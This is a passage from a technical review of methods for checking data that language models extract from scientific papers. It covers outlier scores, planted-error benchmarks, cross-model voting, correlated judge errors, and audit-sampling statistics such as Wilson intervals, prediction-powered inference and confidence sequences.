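In this formula, yᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of a reported value and ỹ is the median of the group. MAD is the median distance from ỹ, and δ₀ is a minimum allowance for ordinary differences between laboratories. The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. The program flags scores above 3.5 or below −3.5.

Suppose five papers report 98, 100, 102, 105 and 10.2. The median is 100, and with δ₀ = 0.03 the last value scores about −22. A conventional score, which measures the distance from the mean in standard deviations, would be only −1.8, because the outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. With five values, the conventional score can't be further from zero than this, however large the error.

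The median-based score fails when there are fewer than three reports. With two, the median is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and neither can score above 0.67. If one report gives 100 and the other gives 10, the two numbers alone don't show which is wrong. A single report is its own median, so it scores zero.

A program that compares values with their median can flag correct values when papers copy an error. If two papers quote a wrong value of 10.2 from a third, and the other two values are 100 and 102, the median of the five is 10.2 and the program flags the two correct values. Manoj and colleagues suggest tracing citations so that a value and its copies count as one source. The comparison also requires that the papers measured under the same conditions.

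When a value has few direct comparisons, a program can check it against similar work instead. The system in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection* (2026) compares each extracted value with those from related papers and ranks the most surprising ones for a person to check. An unusual but correct result would also rank high, so the person still has to decide whether each one is an error.

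### A benchmark with known errors

In real data, nobody knows how many errors the checks have missed. Manoj and colleagues therefore generated an artificial literature of 400 materials and about 1,300 records, and put errors in 15% of the records. Just over half of the materials had only one report, while a few had up to 60. In addition to the main value, 40% of the reports included two quantities whose product should equal it. The seven kinds of error included wrong units, misread digits, values from another material and copied mistakes.

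The researchers combined range limits, the product equation and the outlier score with a small statistical model that predicted each value from the properties of the other materials. The table gives averages over ten artificial literatures.

| Check | Share of all errors caught | Share of flagged records that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product equation | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between reports | 58% | 98% |
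| Statistical model | 72% | 84% |
| All checks combined | 81% | 85% |

The equation caught 82% of the errors in records that had the extra quantities, so its main limit was missing data. The agreement check worked best for materials with more than ten reports, where it caught 86% of the errors. It caught none for materials with one or two reports, but the combined checks still caught 75 to 79% of the errors there, largely because of the statistical model.

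With 1,300 records, these averages mean about 195 errors. The combined checks catch 158 of them, miss 37, and also flag about 28 correct records. If a team deleted every flagged record, roughly 3% of the remaining records would still be wrong.

The checks caught every unit error and nearly all values with the wrong label or condition. They caught 68% of invented values, 57% of misread digits and 55% of values taken from another material. These three kinds of error often produce a number that is normal for the material, which neither a limit nor a comparison would catch.

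The comparison between checks is more reliable than the 81% figure. Manoj and colleagues invented the error mix to resemble their electro-optic data, without measuring the actual mix there, and they warn against using the percentages as forecasts for a real database. The artificial materials were also easier to predict than real ones, which helped the statistical model.

### Checking against reference databases

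Where a trusted database exists, a program can look up the correct value. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four LLMs' answers to 528 questions about chemistry and materials. A program extracted checkable claims, such as a molecular formula, and compared them with databases or physical rules. When a claim failed, the LLM received the reference value and answered again. The share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

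Most of this gain came from two models with openly available weights. GPT-5.5 had made almost no formula errors to begin with.

Detecting an error turned out to be harder than repairing it. Once the program had flagged a wrong claim, the LLM corrected it in 80 to 97% of cases, depending on the type of claim. But the program detected between 19% and 94% of the errors. Polat and colleagues describe the result with the equation

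e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates before and after the check, r_d is the share of errors detected and r_p the share of detected errors repaired. The last term covers new errors, with φ the share of correct answers flagged by mistake and ρ the share of those that the LLM then spoils. For formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. Leaving out the last term gives 0.045, close to the observed 4%.

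For formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is, the program detected only 19% of the errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. Polat and colleagues raised detection to about 95% by sampling several answers and flagging disagreement between them. This method supplied no correct value, so accuracy did not improve, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it also flagged 94% of the correct answers.

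Detection can also fail because of a trivial formatting problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave wrong formulas half the time, but the program caught almost none of them because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

The experiment tested answers to questions, not extraction from papers, where reference databases are less useful. A new measurement usually has no reference value, and even known materials can be hard to look up. An automatic search found all 141 molecules in the test but only 27 of 127 crystal entries.

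### What strict checks lose

A check can reject correct values when its reference values are for a slightly different quantity. Polat and colleagues' program flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The reference database held calculated band gaps, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. Replacing the flagged values with the reference values would have put 107 errors into the data.

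False alarms also matter more as extraction improves. In Manoj and colleagues' benchmark, 85% of flagged records were wrong when errors made up 15% of the data, but only 55% when errors made up 5%. A team that keeps the same thresholds after switching to a better extractor will discard more correct records for every error it removes.

The correct records that a strict check removes are often the unusual ones. Lu accepts this risk, arguing that rejecting a real measurement loses one record, while accepting a wrong one silently corrupts the database. But an exceptional measurement may be the record a researcher most wants to find. A 150 K limit for copper-based superconductors would have removed the false 175 K value, but it would also remove a real discovery at 160 K.

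Shabih and colleagues exclude solar cells with an efficiency of 27.5% or more, mainly to keep out cells that stack two light-absorbing layers. If an ordinary cell reached that efficiency, the database would omit it, and progress would seem to level off just below the limit.

Manoj and colleagues reject values that break a strict physical law but hold most other suspicious ones for review. They record the reason in both cases, so they can restore a value if the rule proves wrong. For example, some papers write the electro-optic coefficient as γ instead of r, so a strict label check would have discarded all five coefficients of one crystal. The team recovered them by adding γ to the list of accepted symbols.

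## Using models to check models

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a paper, but not that it supports the extracted value. Checking that requires reading the passage, and many pipelines use a language model to do it. This may be the same model that extracted the data or a different one, and either can misread the passage in the same way the extractor did.

### Running one model several times

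LLM output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeating an extraction and keeping the most common value removes errors that occur in only a few runs, but not errors that the model makes every time.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 18 papers about how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. Each model read each paper five times and had to report two binding constants and five conditions, such as the temperature and the form of the protein. Across the seven models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in only some runs, and 4.4% were wrong in all five.

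Taking a majority vote across several runs of a model helps most when the model is erratic. Kimi K2.6 scored between 78% and 80% in four runs and 95% in the fifth, and a majority vote across the five got 89% of the values right. GPT-5.5 averaged 95.7%, and voting raised this only to 96.7%.

Disagreement between runs is also a useful warning. In a second task, the models answered 23 yes-or-no questions about the methods in each of ten papers on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. On questions where two human reviewers agreed, a model's answer matched theirs 93.2% of the time when all five runs gave the same answer. The match rate fell to 65.0% when the runs split four to one and to 55.2% when they split three to two. A team that uses this method should therefore check the paper even if only one run differs.

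*A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Elhuyar, a system that extracts every value ten times. It discards values that appear in only one or two runs and sends those with limited agreement to a person. In a pilot on five papers about irradiated tungsten, Elhuyar produced only 14 data points, all of them correct. But the pilot didn't measure how many correct values the system discarded. If a model usually misreads a table and gets it right once in ten runs, Elhuyar discards the correct value.

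More repeats soon stop adding information. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item by the same model, then n ratings are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge, ten times each, whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On the benchmark's main set, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.8, ten ratings are worth 1.22, and no number of repeats can exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and the figures may differ for leading models.

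### Voting across several models

Votes from different models can also remove errors that one model repeats in every run. In the organoid task, repeated runs of a single model agreed with the reviewers at most 89.2% of the time, while a vote across three models reached 92.1% and a vote across five reached 93.3%.

Comparing models also exposed mistakes in the human-made reference data for the calcium task, including a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature. Romanov and colleagues noticed them because almost every model's output differed from the reference. A mistake shared by all the models would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to check the paper itself.

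Some teams use a third model only to settle disputes. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations, two LLMs assessed each study and agreed on 90.1% of 29,470 judgements about whether a study contained a given kind of evidence. A third model, given both assessments, decided the disputed fields. This saves work, but if the first two models make the same error, the third never checks it. The review does not claim that two LLM judges are equivalent to two independent human extractors.

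### Judges that read the quotation or the document

A judge can also assess a finished record. If it sees only the stored quotation, it can catch a value that the quotation contradicts or doesn't mention, but it can't detect that the next paragraph is about a different sample or that the extractor skipped a table.

The neutron-scattering project *TASCopilot* tested a judge that was the same model as the extractor, Gemma 4. The judge flagged 32 of 69 wrong values and 30 of 224 correct ones, so it missed more than half of the errors. About half of its flags were right, but that share would fall if errors were less common, and nearly a quarter of these values were wrong. At the same rates, in a set of 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, it would flag 23 wrong values and 127 correct ones. Reviewers had examined suspicious records first, so the rates could differ in a random sample.

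A judge that reads the whole document can use context that the quotation leaves out, and it can look for missing values. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that received the document, the list of fields and the extractor's answers, and could change those answers. The judge's values matched the reference in 80.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% for the extractor. The gap was wider on difficult cases (76.6% against 61.1%). One likely reason is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. But a judge given a plausible answer may accept it too readily.

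### Extracting again without the first answer

Blind re-extraction avoids that problem. A checker fills in the fields from the document without seeing the first result, and a program then compares the two versions.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of research on a method for balancing training data, used this design. Separate AI sessions recoded a random sample using only the papers and the coding rules. The two passes agreed on 84.2% of 1,706 values, leaving about 270 differences. Adjudicators who saw the two answers in random order corrected 13 values and filled in 112 that the first pass had left blank. Most of the repairs were to omissions, which a judge that checked only the filled fields would have missed.

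The agreement rate between models depends on how a team counts blank answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) had models from three families re-extract data from 150 papers that evaluate AI. All three gave an answer for the main AI model in 101 papers, and they named the same one in 80 of those, or 79%. If a blank counts as a disagreement, the rate falls to 53% of the 150 papers. The study's plan was to halt extraction if agreement fell below 80%, but the team did not halt it.

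Blind re-extraction can recover a value that the first extractor skipped. It can't recover a paper that the search never found.

### Tests with planted errors

Manoj and colleagues used planted errors to compare automatic checks, and the same method works for testing models that check data. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. They had extracted a table by hand from ten documents about health and urban planning. Claude's review of the original table described the extraction as accurate and suggested 53 changes, 12 of them potentially useful.

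They then added wrong dates, wrong policy types and random sentences, and swapped the contents of two columns and of some rows. Claude found two of the 39 errors, a wrong date and a random sentence. It missed both kinds of swap, which had put wrong text into 40 cells, and cited page numbers as the source of that text. So a page number from a checker is no evidence that it found the text on that page.

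The task was difficult because Claude had to compare a large table with five documents at a time, and the prompt asked for a general review rather than a decision on each cell. The model is also two years old. The result shows how a casual request for a review can fail, but it doesn't give an error rate for current models that check one field at a time.

A newer test gave the checker smaller tasks. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used three small Qwen3 models to write questions and answers from 1,500 passages of contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Each model produced 8,000 to 8,500 examples, and the researchers planted faults in about 20% of them. One LLM judge, or gate, then checked the claims in each answer against its source passage. A second gate scored the example's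 general quality without seeing the passage.

For the two larger generators, the gates caught 82 to 90% of the examples that contradicted their passage or came from the wrong domain. They caught only 24 to 42% of the examples with a planted fault in instruction quality.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. A natural error has already got past one model, and a similar model may miss it too. In the neutron-scattering project, where the errors were natural, the judge caught fewer than half.

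### Does it help to store the exact passage?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether a judge does better with the exact source passage than with one that a search retrieves afterwards. They used 3,507 dialogue responses that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful to a source. The table gives F1 scores for judges of three sizes.

| What the judge used | 14 billion parameters | 27 billion | 35 billion |
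|---|---|---|---|
| The exact source passage | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 |
| A passage retrieved afterwards | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| A general quality score, no passage | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

Having the exact passage helped the two larger judges slightly but not the smallest. Providing it takes little extra work, because the pipeline only has to store the passage when it creates the record. The quality score was useless for this purpose and rejected more than half of the faithful responses at every judge size.

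The two gates rejected largely different generated examples. With the largest judge, both gates rejected only 28 to 32% of the examples that at least one of them rejected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a pipeline needs both gates. But the quality gate rejects many faithful responses, and these false alarms may account for some of the difference.

When the pipeline rejects an example, a diagnostic step looks for the cause, changes the settings and generates the example again. With the largest generator, 88.5% of examples eventually passed, compared with 72.2% when the pipeline retried without the diagnosis. A higher pass rate doesn't prove that the data is better, because each new attempt gives errors that the gates can't detect another chance to get through. The problem grows if the same biased checker filters the data in every round of training.

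### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose a database has 100,000 records and the extractor gets 5% of them wrong, or 5,000. Two checkers then review the records, and each misses 20% of errors. The first checker misses 1,000. If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second catches 800 of those, leaving 200 wrong records, or 0.2% of the database.

Suppose instead that the remaining errors are hard for both checkers, perhaps because they come from the same confusing table layout. The second checker still misses 20% of errors overall, but it misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed. It then removes only 200 errors instead of 800, which leaves 800 wrong records, or 0.8%.

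In general, if each checker misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

m² + ρm(1 − m)

of the errors. With m = 0.2, the 0.8% case corresponds to a ρ of 0.75. A team can't tell the two cases apart from each checker's own miss rate. It has to know how often they fail together, or check a random sample of the accepted records by hand.

### Measured correlations between models

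No measurement matches this case exactly, but several studies have compared the errors of different models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that shared answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Some of the errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree.

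More recent models make fewer errors but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91 to 93% of cases, but the three were all wrong on the same case 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Using leading models from different companies did not help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that, among hundreds of older models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors.

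Forecasts gave the highest correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models' predictions on 568 questions about real events. The last column of the table uses the n_eff formula above.

| Study | Models | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
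| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 |

If the two checkers' misses in the example had a correlation of 0.39, about 510 wrong records would remain, rising to about 650 at a correlation of 0.56.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

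Shared errors are only part of the explanation, because the vote also gave weak models as much weight as strong ones. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%, so voting is a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which model is best. Using the best model alone may work better if the team knows which one it is.

### From exams and forecasts to extraction

These correlations probably overstate how often models share errors when they extract data from a document, because the document normally contains the answer. The legal models had to answer from memory, and some of the questions that nearly all of them failed depended on a document they had not received or on a court ruling from after their training.

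Forecasting is even less similar. A forecast's error is the gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so when an unlikely event occurs, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Their errors are therefore highly correlated even if they work independently.

Whether models make the same error also depends on the form of the answer. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong ones, so models that guess will often choose the same answer. Two models that misread a table can report different numbers, and the mismatch reveals the error. The correlations are therefore a better guide to judges that accept or reject a record than to blind re-extraction.

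The calcium study provides some direct evidence from extraction. On one of the three hardest papers, Claude Opus 4.7 got nothing right while Kimi K2.6 scored 94%. On another, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Comparing the models' answers would expose errors like these. On the third paper, all seven models scored between 60% and 83%, so they could have made more of the same errors.

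Extraction can also lead models to make the same errors for reasons that don't arise in exams. Two of the calcium papers existed only as scanned images, and the conversion to text had corrupted the exponents. In the hardest papers, the correct value was in the text, while the tables listed other constants, some of which contradicted it. There seems to be no good measurement of how strongly current models' errors correlate in this kind of work, so the 0.8% in the example is plausible but not measured.

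### Reducing shared errors

Better models can make fewer shared errors even if their errors are more correlated. By Hossain and colleagues' figures, two leading models with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on about 5% of items, compared with about 16% for two small models with an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.20.

The errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a pair with one of each would both be wrong on about 4% of items. But they would disagree on about a third of items, compared with 6 or 7% for two leading models, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. A simple vote doesn't solve this, since the mixed panel of 11 models was right on 91.5% of items, slightly less than the 93.3% for the panel of three leading models.

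Giving the checker different evidence can help where switching to a different model can't. For example, a checker that reads the page image could catch digits changed during conversion to text, which the judges in the superconductor audit could not detect.

Blind re-extraction prevents the first answer from influencing the second. It is most useful when the second extractor is a different model working from a different conversion of the paper, because two passes with the same model, text and instructions can still make the same mistake.

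Clearer instructions can prevent errors before any check takes place. After people reviewed the first results, *TASCopilot* rewrote its extraction prompt and ran the same model on the same 33 papers. Reviewers found 56 of 59 sampled facts correct and supported by a sound quotation, compared with 186 of 268 before. The two samples are not directly comparable, because the first review started with suspicious records and the second sample was random.

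## Audit sampling: estimating the errors that remain

Checks and model judges remove wrong records, but their logs do not show how many are left. Suppose a verifier correctly rejects 1,000 of 10,000 records in each of two databases. If the first database started with 1,050 wrong records and the second with 3,000, the logs look the same even though 50 wrong records remain in the first and 2,000 in the second. Manoj and colleagues' pipeline stopped 402 of its 816 candidate values, yet 27% of the values it accepted from the three audited papers were wrong.

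To estimate how many errors remain in the accepted records, someone has to examine an audit sample, which is a set of those records drawn by a known random rule. If every accepted record has the same chance of selection, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole database. This is true even for kinds of error that nobody thought to write a check for. The 27% above lacks this guarantee because the team audited three papers for which it had reference values, not a random sample.

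### How much a sample can show

The simplest case is a sample without errors. If a share p of the records is wrong, the chance that n random records are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After 300 correct records, a team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In a database of a million records, that still allows nearly 10,000 errors. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 records without a single error.

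*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) applied the rule to 35,618 job advertisements that a small LLM had labelled as remote or not. In 28,500 of them, the model had not flagged the job as remote and the text contained no keyword for remote work. Auditors read 336 of these and found no remote jobs, so the true share of remote jobs among the 28,500 was probably below 0.9%, or about 250 advertisements.

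When the sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With p̂ as the share of errors in the sample and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 15 of 300 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% |
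| 150 of 3,000 | 5% | 4.3% to 5.8% |

The textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would run from −0.1% to 2.1% in the second row, even though an error rate cannot be negative. The upper limit in the first row is higher than the rule-of-three limit, mainly because the Wilson interval splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two sides, while the rule of three puts all of it on one side.

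For planning, the textbook interval is good enough. To measure a rate near p within a margin of d, a team needs about

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

records. For an error rate near 5%, a margin of two percentage points takes about 460 records and a margin of one point about 1,830. The size of the database does not appear in the formula, so a sample that is large enough for 100,000 records is also large enough for 100 million.

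The formulas assume that the records are independent. Auditors often prefer to draw a few papers and check several records from each, so that they don't have to open a new paper for every record. But records from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so, like repeated ratings from one model, they give less information than the same number of independent ones. If the correlation between records from the same paper is 0.3, checking ten records from each of 30 papers gives as much information as checking 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent records.

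### Auditing omissions

Auditors cannot find missing records by sampling only the accepted ones. They also have to sample what the pipeline left out: papers that the screening step rejected, papers marked "no data", fields marked empty, or pages that a filter dropped. They can do this only if the team has kept these items, or at least a list of them.

Suppose a pipeline marks 100,000 papers as containing no data. Auditors read 300 of these at random and find that three do contain data. This gives an estimate of 1,000 missed papers (1% of 100,000), with a Wilson interval of roughly 340 to 2,900. If the pipeline correctly found data in 9,000 other papers, its paper-level recall is about 90%, but it could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

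Auditing rejected papers gives a wide interval for the number of omissions because omissions are rare among them. Rejected papers also take longer to check, since an auditor can compare an accepted value with one sentence in the source but has to read a whole paper to confirm that it contains no data. Teams therefore have good reasons to audit only what they accepted, which tells them their precision without measuring their recall.

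Even an omission audit covers only papers that entered the pipeline, so it would not have found the nine that LitCurate's search never returned. To estimate such losses, a team needs a sample from outside the pipeline, such as random papers from the field's main journals.

### Dividing the budget between groups

Error rates usually differ between parts of a dataset, and auditors can exploit this. In stratified sampling, they divide the records into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. With Wₛ as a stratum's share of the database and p̂ₛ as the error rate found in it, the overall estimate and its approximate variance are

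p̂ = Σ Wₛp̂ₛ and Var(p̂) ≈ Σ Wₛ²p̂ₛ(1 − p̂ₛ)/nₛ

Suppose a database has 90,000 records from digital papers, 1% of them wrong, and 10,000 from scans, 20% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2.9%. The auditors can check 600 records. They could sample each stratum in proportion to its size, or they could use Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's sample size nₛ proportional to Nₛ√(pₛ(1 − pₛ)), where Nₛ is the number of records in the stratum and pₛ is its error rate. Neyman allocation takes more records from strata that are large or have variable outcomes.

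| Design | Digital papers checked | Scans checked | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 540 | about 60 | ±1.3 points |
| In proportion to size | 540 | 60 | ±1.3 points |
| Neyman allocation | 415 | 185 | ±1.0 point |

A simple random sample would need about 1,000 records to match the last row.

The auditors have to weight the results afterwards. The Neyman sample would contain about 41 errors in 600 records, or 6.9%, because scans make up a far larger share of the sample than of the database. Weighting each stratum by its true share brings the estimate back to 2.9%.

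Neyman allocation also requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. The usual solution is to estimate them from a pilot sample. But if the pilot finds no errors among 100 digital papers, the formula assigns that stratum no further checks, although by the rule of three it could still contain 2,700 wrong records. Farahat avoids this by using the rule's upper limit, 3/n, as the error rate instead of zero.

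The best allocation also depends on what the audit is meant to estimate. A team that needs a reliable error rate for each language in a corpus should check a similar number of pages in each, even if some languages make up a tiny share of the corpus. Under Neyman allocation, the team would check almost no pages in those languages.

### Reviewing the most suspicious records first

A team that mainly wants to correct errors can do better than random sampling by reviewing the most suspicious records first. Manoj and colleagues score each record by dividing the result of each automatic check by that check's flagging threshold and taking the largest ratio. In their artificial benchmark, where 15% of about 1,300 records were wrong, reviewing the highest-scoring 10% of records found 64% of the errors, and reviewing the top 15% found 83%. Random review would have found 10% and 15%.

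A person who reads the 195 most suspicious records finds about 162 errors, compared with 29 in a random 195. But this review cannot estimate the error rate of the whole database, because about 83% of the records it covers are wrong, a much higher share than in the database overall. It also provides no information about the other 1,105 records. The researchers knew that 33 errors remained among those only because they had planted the errors themselves.

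Ranking also works only as well as the scores behind it. One of the team's checks, a statistical model, flagged 20 of 232 real electro-optic records, but about half of those had legitimate values. Errors that look normal rank low, so reviewers reach them last.

The two methods work well together. A team can review the top of the list in full, correct the errors it finds, and then draw a random sample from the rest. This is a stratified audit in which the team reads one stratum completely, so all the uncertainty comes from the other. If a random sample of 300 of the remaining 1,105 records contained nine errors, the team would estimate that 33 errors remained in the database.

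### Correcting an estimate with an audit sample

People often build a dataset to calculate a statistic, such as the share of papers that report a side effect. A method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) can use an audit sample to correct that statistic without correcting the individual records.

Let fᵢ be the model's label for record i and yᵢ the correct one. For every record, y = f − (f − y), so the same is true of the averages:

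mean of y = mean of f − mean of (f − y)

The team knows the first term on the right exactly, because the model has labelled every record. The second term is the model's average error, which a random audit sample can estimate. With N records, n of them audited, the corrected estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − yⱼ)

where the second sum covers only the audited records. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, provided that the sample is random and the auditors are right.

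Suppose a model reads 100,000 abstracts and marks 30% of them as reports of clinical trials. A person checks 500 at random and finds that the model wrongly marked 40 as trials and missed 15. In this sample, the model overcounts trials by (40 − 15)/500, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of their share is 25%.

The uncertainty now depends on how much the model's errors vary. Here their variance is 0.11 − 0.05², or 0.1075, which gives a margin of ±2.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give ±3.8 points, and the team would need about 870 of them to match the corrected estimate. But if the model were wrong on a quarter of the abstracts, equally often in each direction, the margin would be ±4.4 points, and the team would do better to ignore the model's labels.

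The correction fixes the average but leaves the individual labels unchanged. Of the 500 audited labels, 55 were wrong, so about 11,000 of the 100,000 are still wrong after the correction. The correction is enough for someone who needs only the share of clinical trials, but it does not help someone who trains a model on the labels.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some records are more likely to be audited than others. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the core of both methods as a substitute value for each record:

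ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is a prediction of the correct label, πᵢ is the known probability that the record enters the audit, and Sᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Suppose the prediction is 0, the correct label is 1 and the probability is 0.1. The record gets the value 10 if it is audited, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1, the correct label. The researcher then uses these values in the regression in place of the labels. PPI uses the model's output as the prediction, while DSL uses the audited records to learn a better one.

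Wang and Li compared the methods on three collections of texts, using labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B and 300 to 500 human judgements. DSL estimated the regression coefficients more accurately than the human judgements alone in all nine combinations of collection and model. Using the model's probabilities for each category, rather than just its top choice, made DSL slightly more accurate. PPI was less reliable. On hate speech, it did worse than the human judgements alone with two of the three models, even when it used the probabilities.

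On two of the three collections, the uncorrected labels were closer to the truth than DSL in five of six cases. A correction removes bias but adds the random variation of a small audit sample, so when the bias is small, it adds more error than it removes. But nobody can know the bias is small without an audit.

### Audits that may stop at any time

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but auditors rarely fix one. They look at the results as they come in and stop when the interval seems narrow enough or the error rate falls below a target. Each look adds another chance that the interval misses the true error rate. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses it is about 19% instead of 5%.

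A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true error rate, so the auditors can stop whenever they like. One way to construct it is to test each possible error rate with a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against, say, a rate of 3%, at odds that would be fair if 3% were correct. The auditors rule out 3% if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, because the chance of ever getting there would be at most 5% if 3% were correct. The interval consists of the rates not yet ruled out.

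*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such bets with a rule for choosing which items to audit. As each item arrives, the system calculates how uncertain the human label is, given the outputs of several LLMs and the labels so far. It sends uncertain items to a person more often, but gives every item a minimum chance of selection. Without that minimum, mistakes that the LLMs make confidently might never be audited. The system then weights each human label by the inverse of the item's selection probability, as DSL does.

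On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. A random sample of fixed size needs at most 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width, so being able to stop at any time still requires extra labels.

### When accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

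Many teams skip these corrections if a model agrees well with human labels. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show why that can go wrong. Yang and Wang generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true coefficient of 1.0, and had three artificial annotators label them.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
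| Errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mostly in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth. Its random errors weakened the measured effect, while the other two annotators made errors that depended on the drug, the variable under study.

Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found the same problem in a current model. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles that a crowd of people had already rated for toxicity. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply,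 while by the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12. An audit using 1,000 human labels was enough to rule out the rise.

The intervals from that audit can be unreliable if its comments are sampled uniformly at random. In Yue's simulations, for the worst combination of model, dataset and question, nominal 95% intervals from uniform samples contained the right answer in only 55% of audits with an improved version of PPI and 79% with DSL. The answers to some questions depended heavily on a few comments in short discussions, and a small uniform sample seldom includes those comments. Yue's own method samples them more often, with known probabilities, and its intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels.

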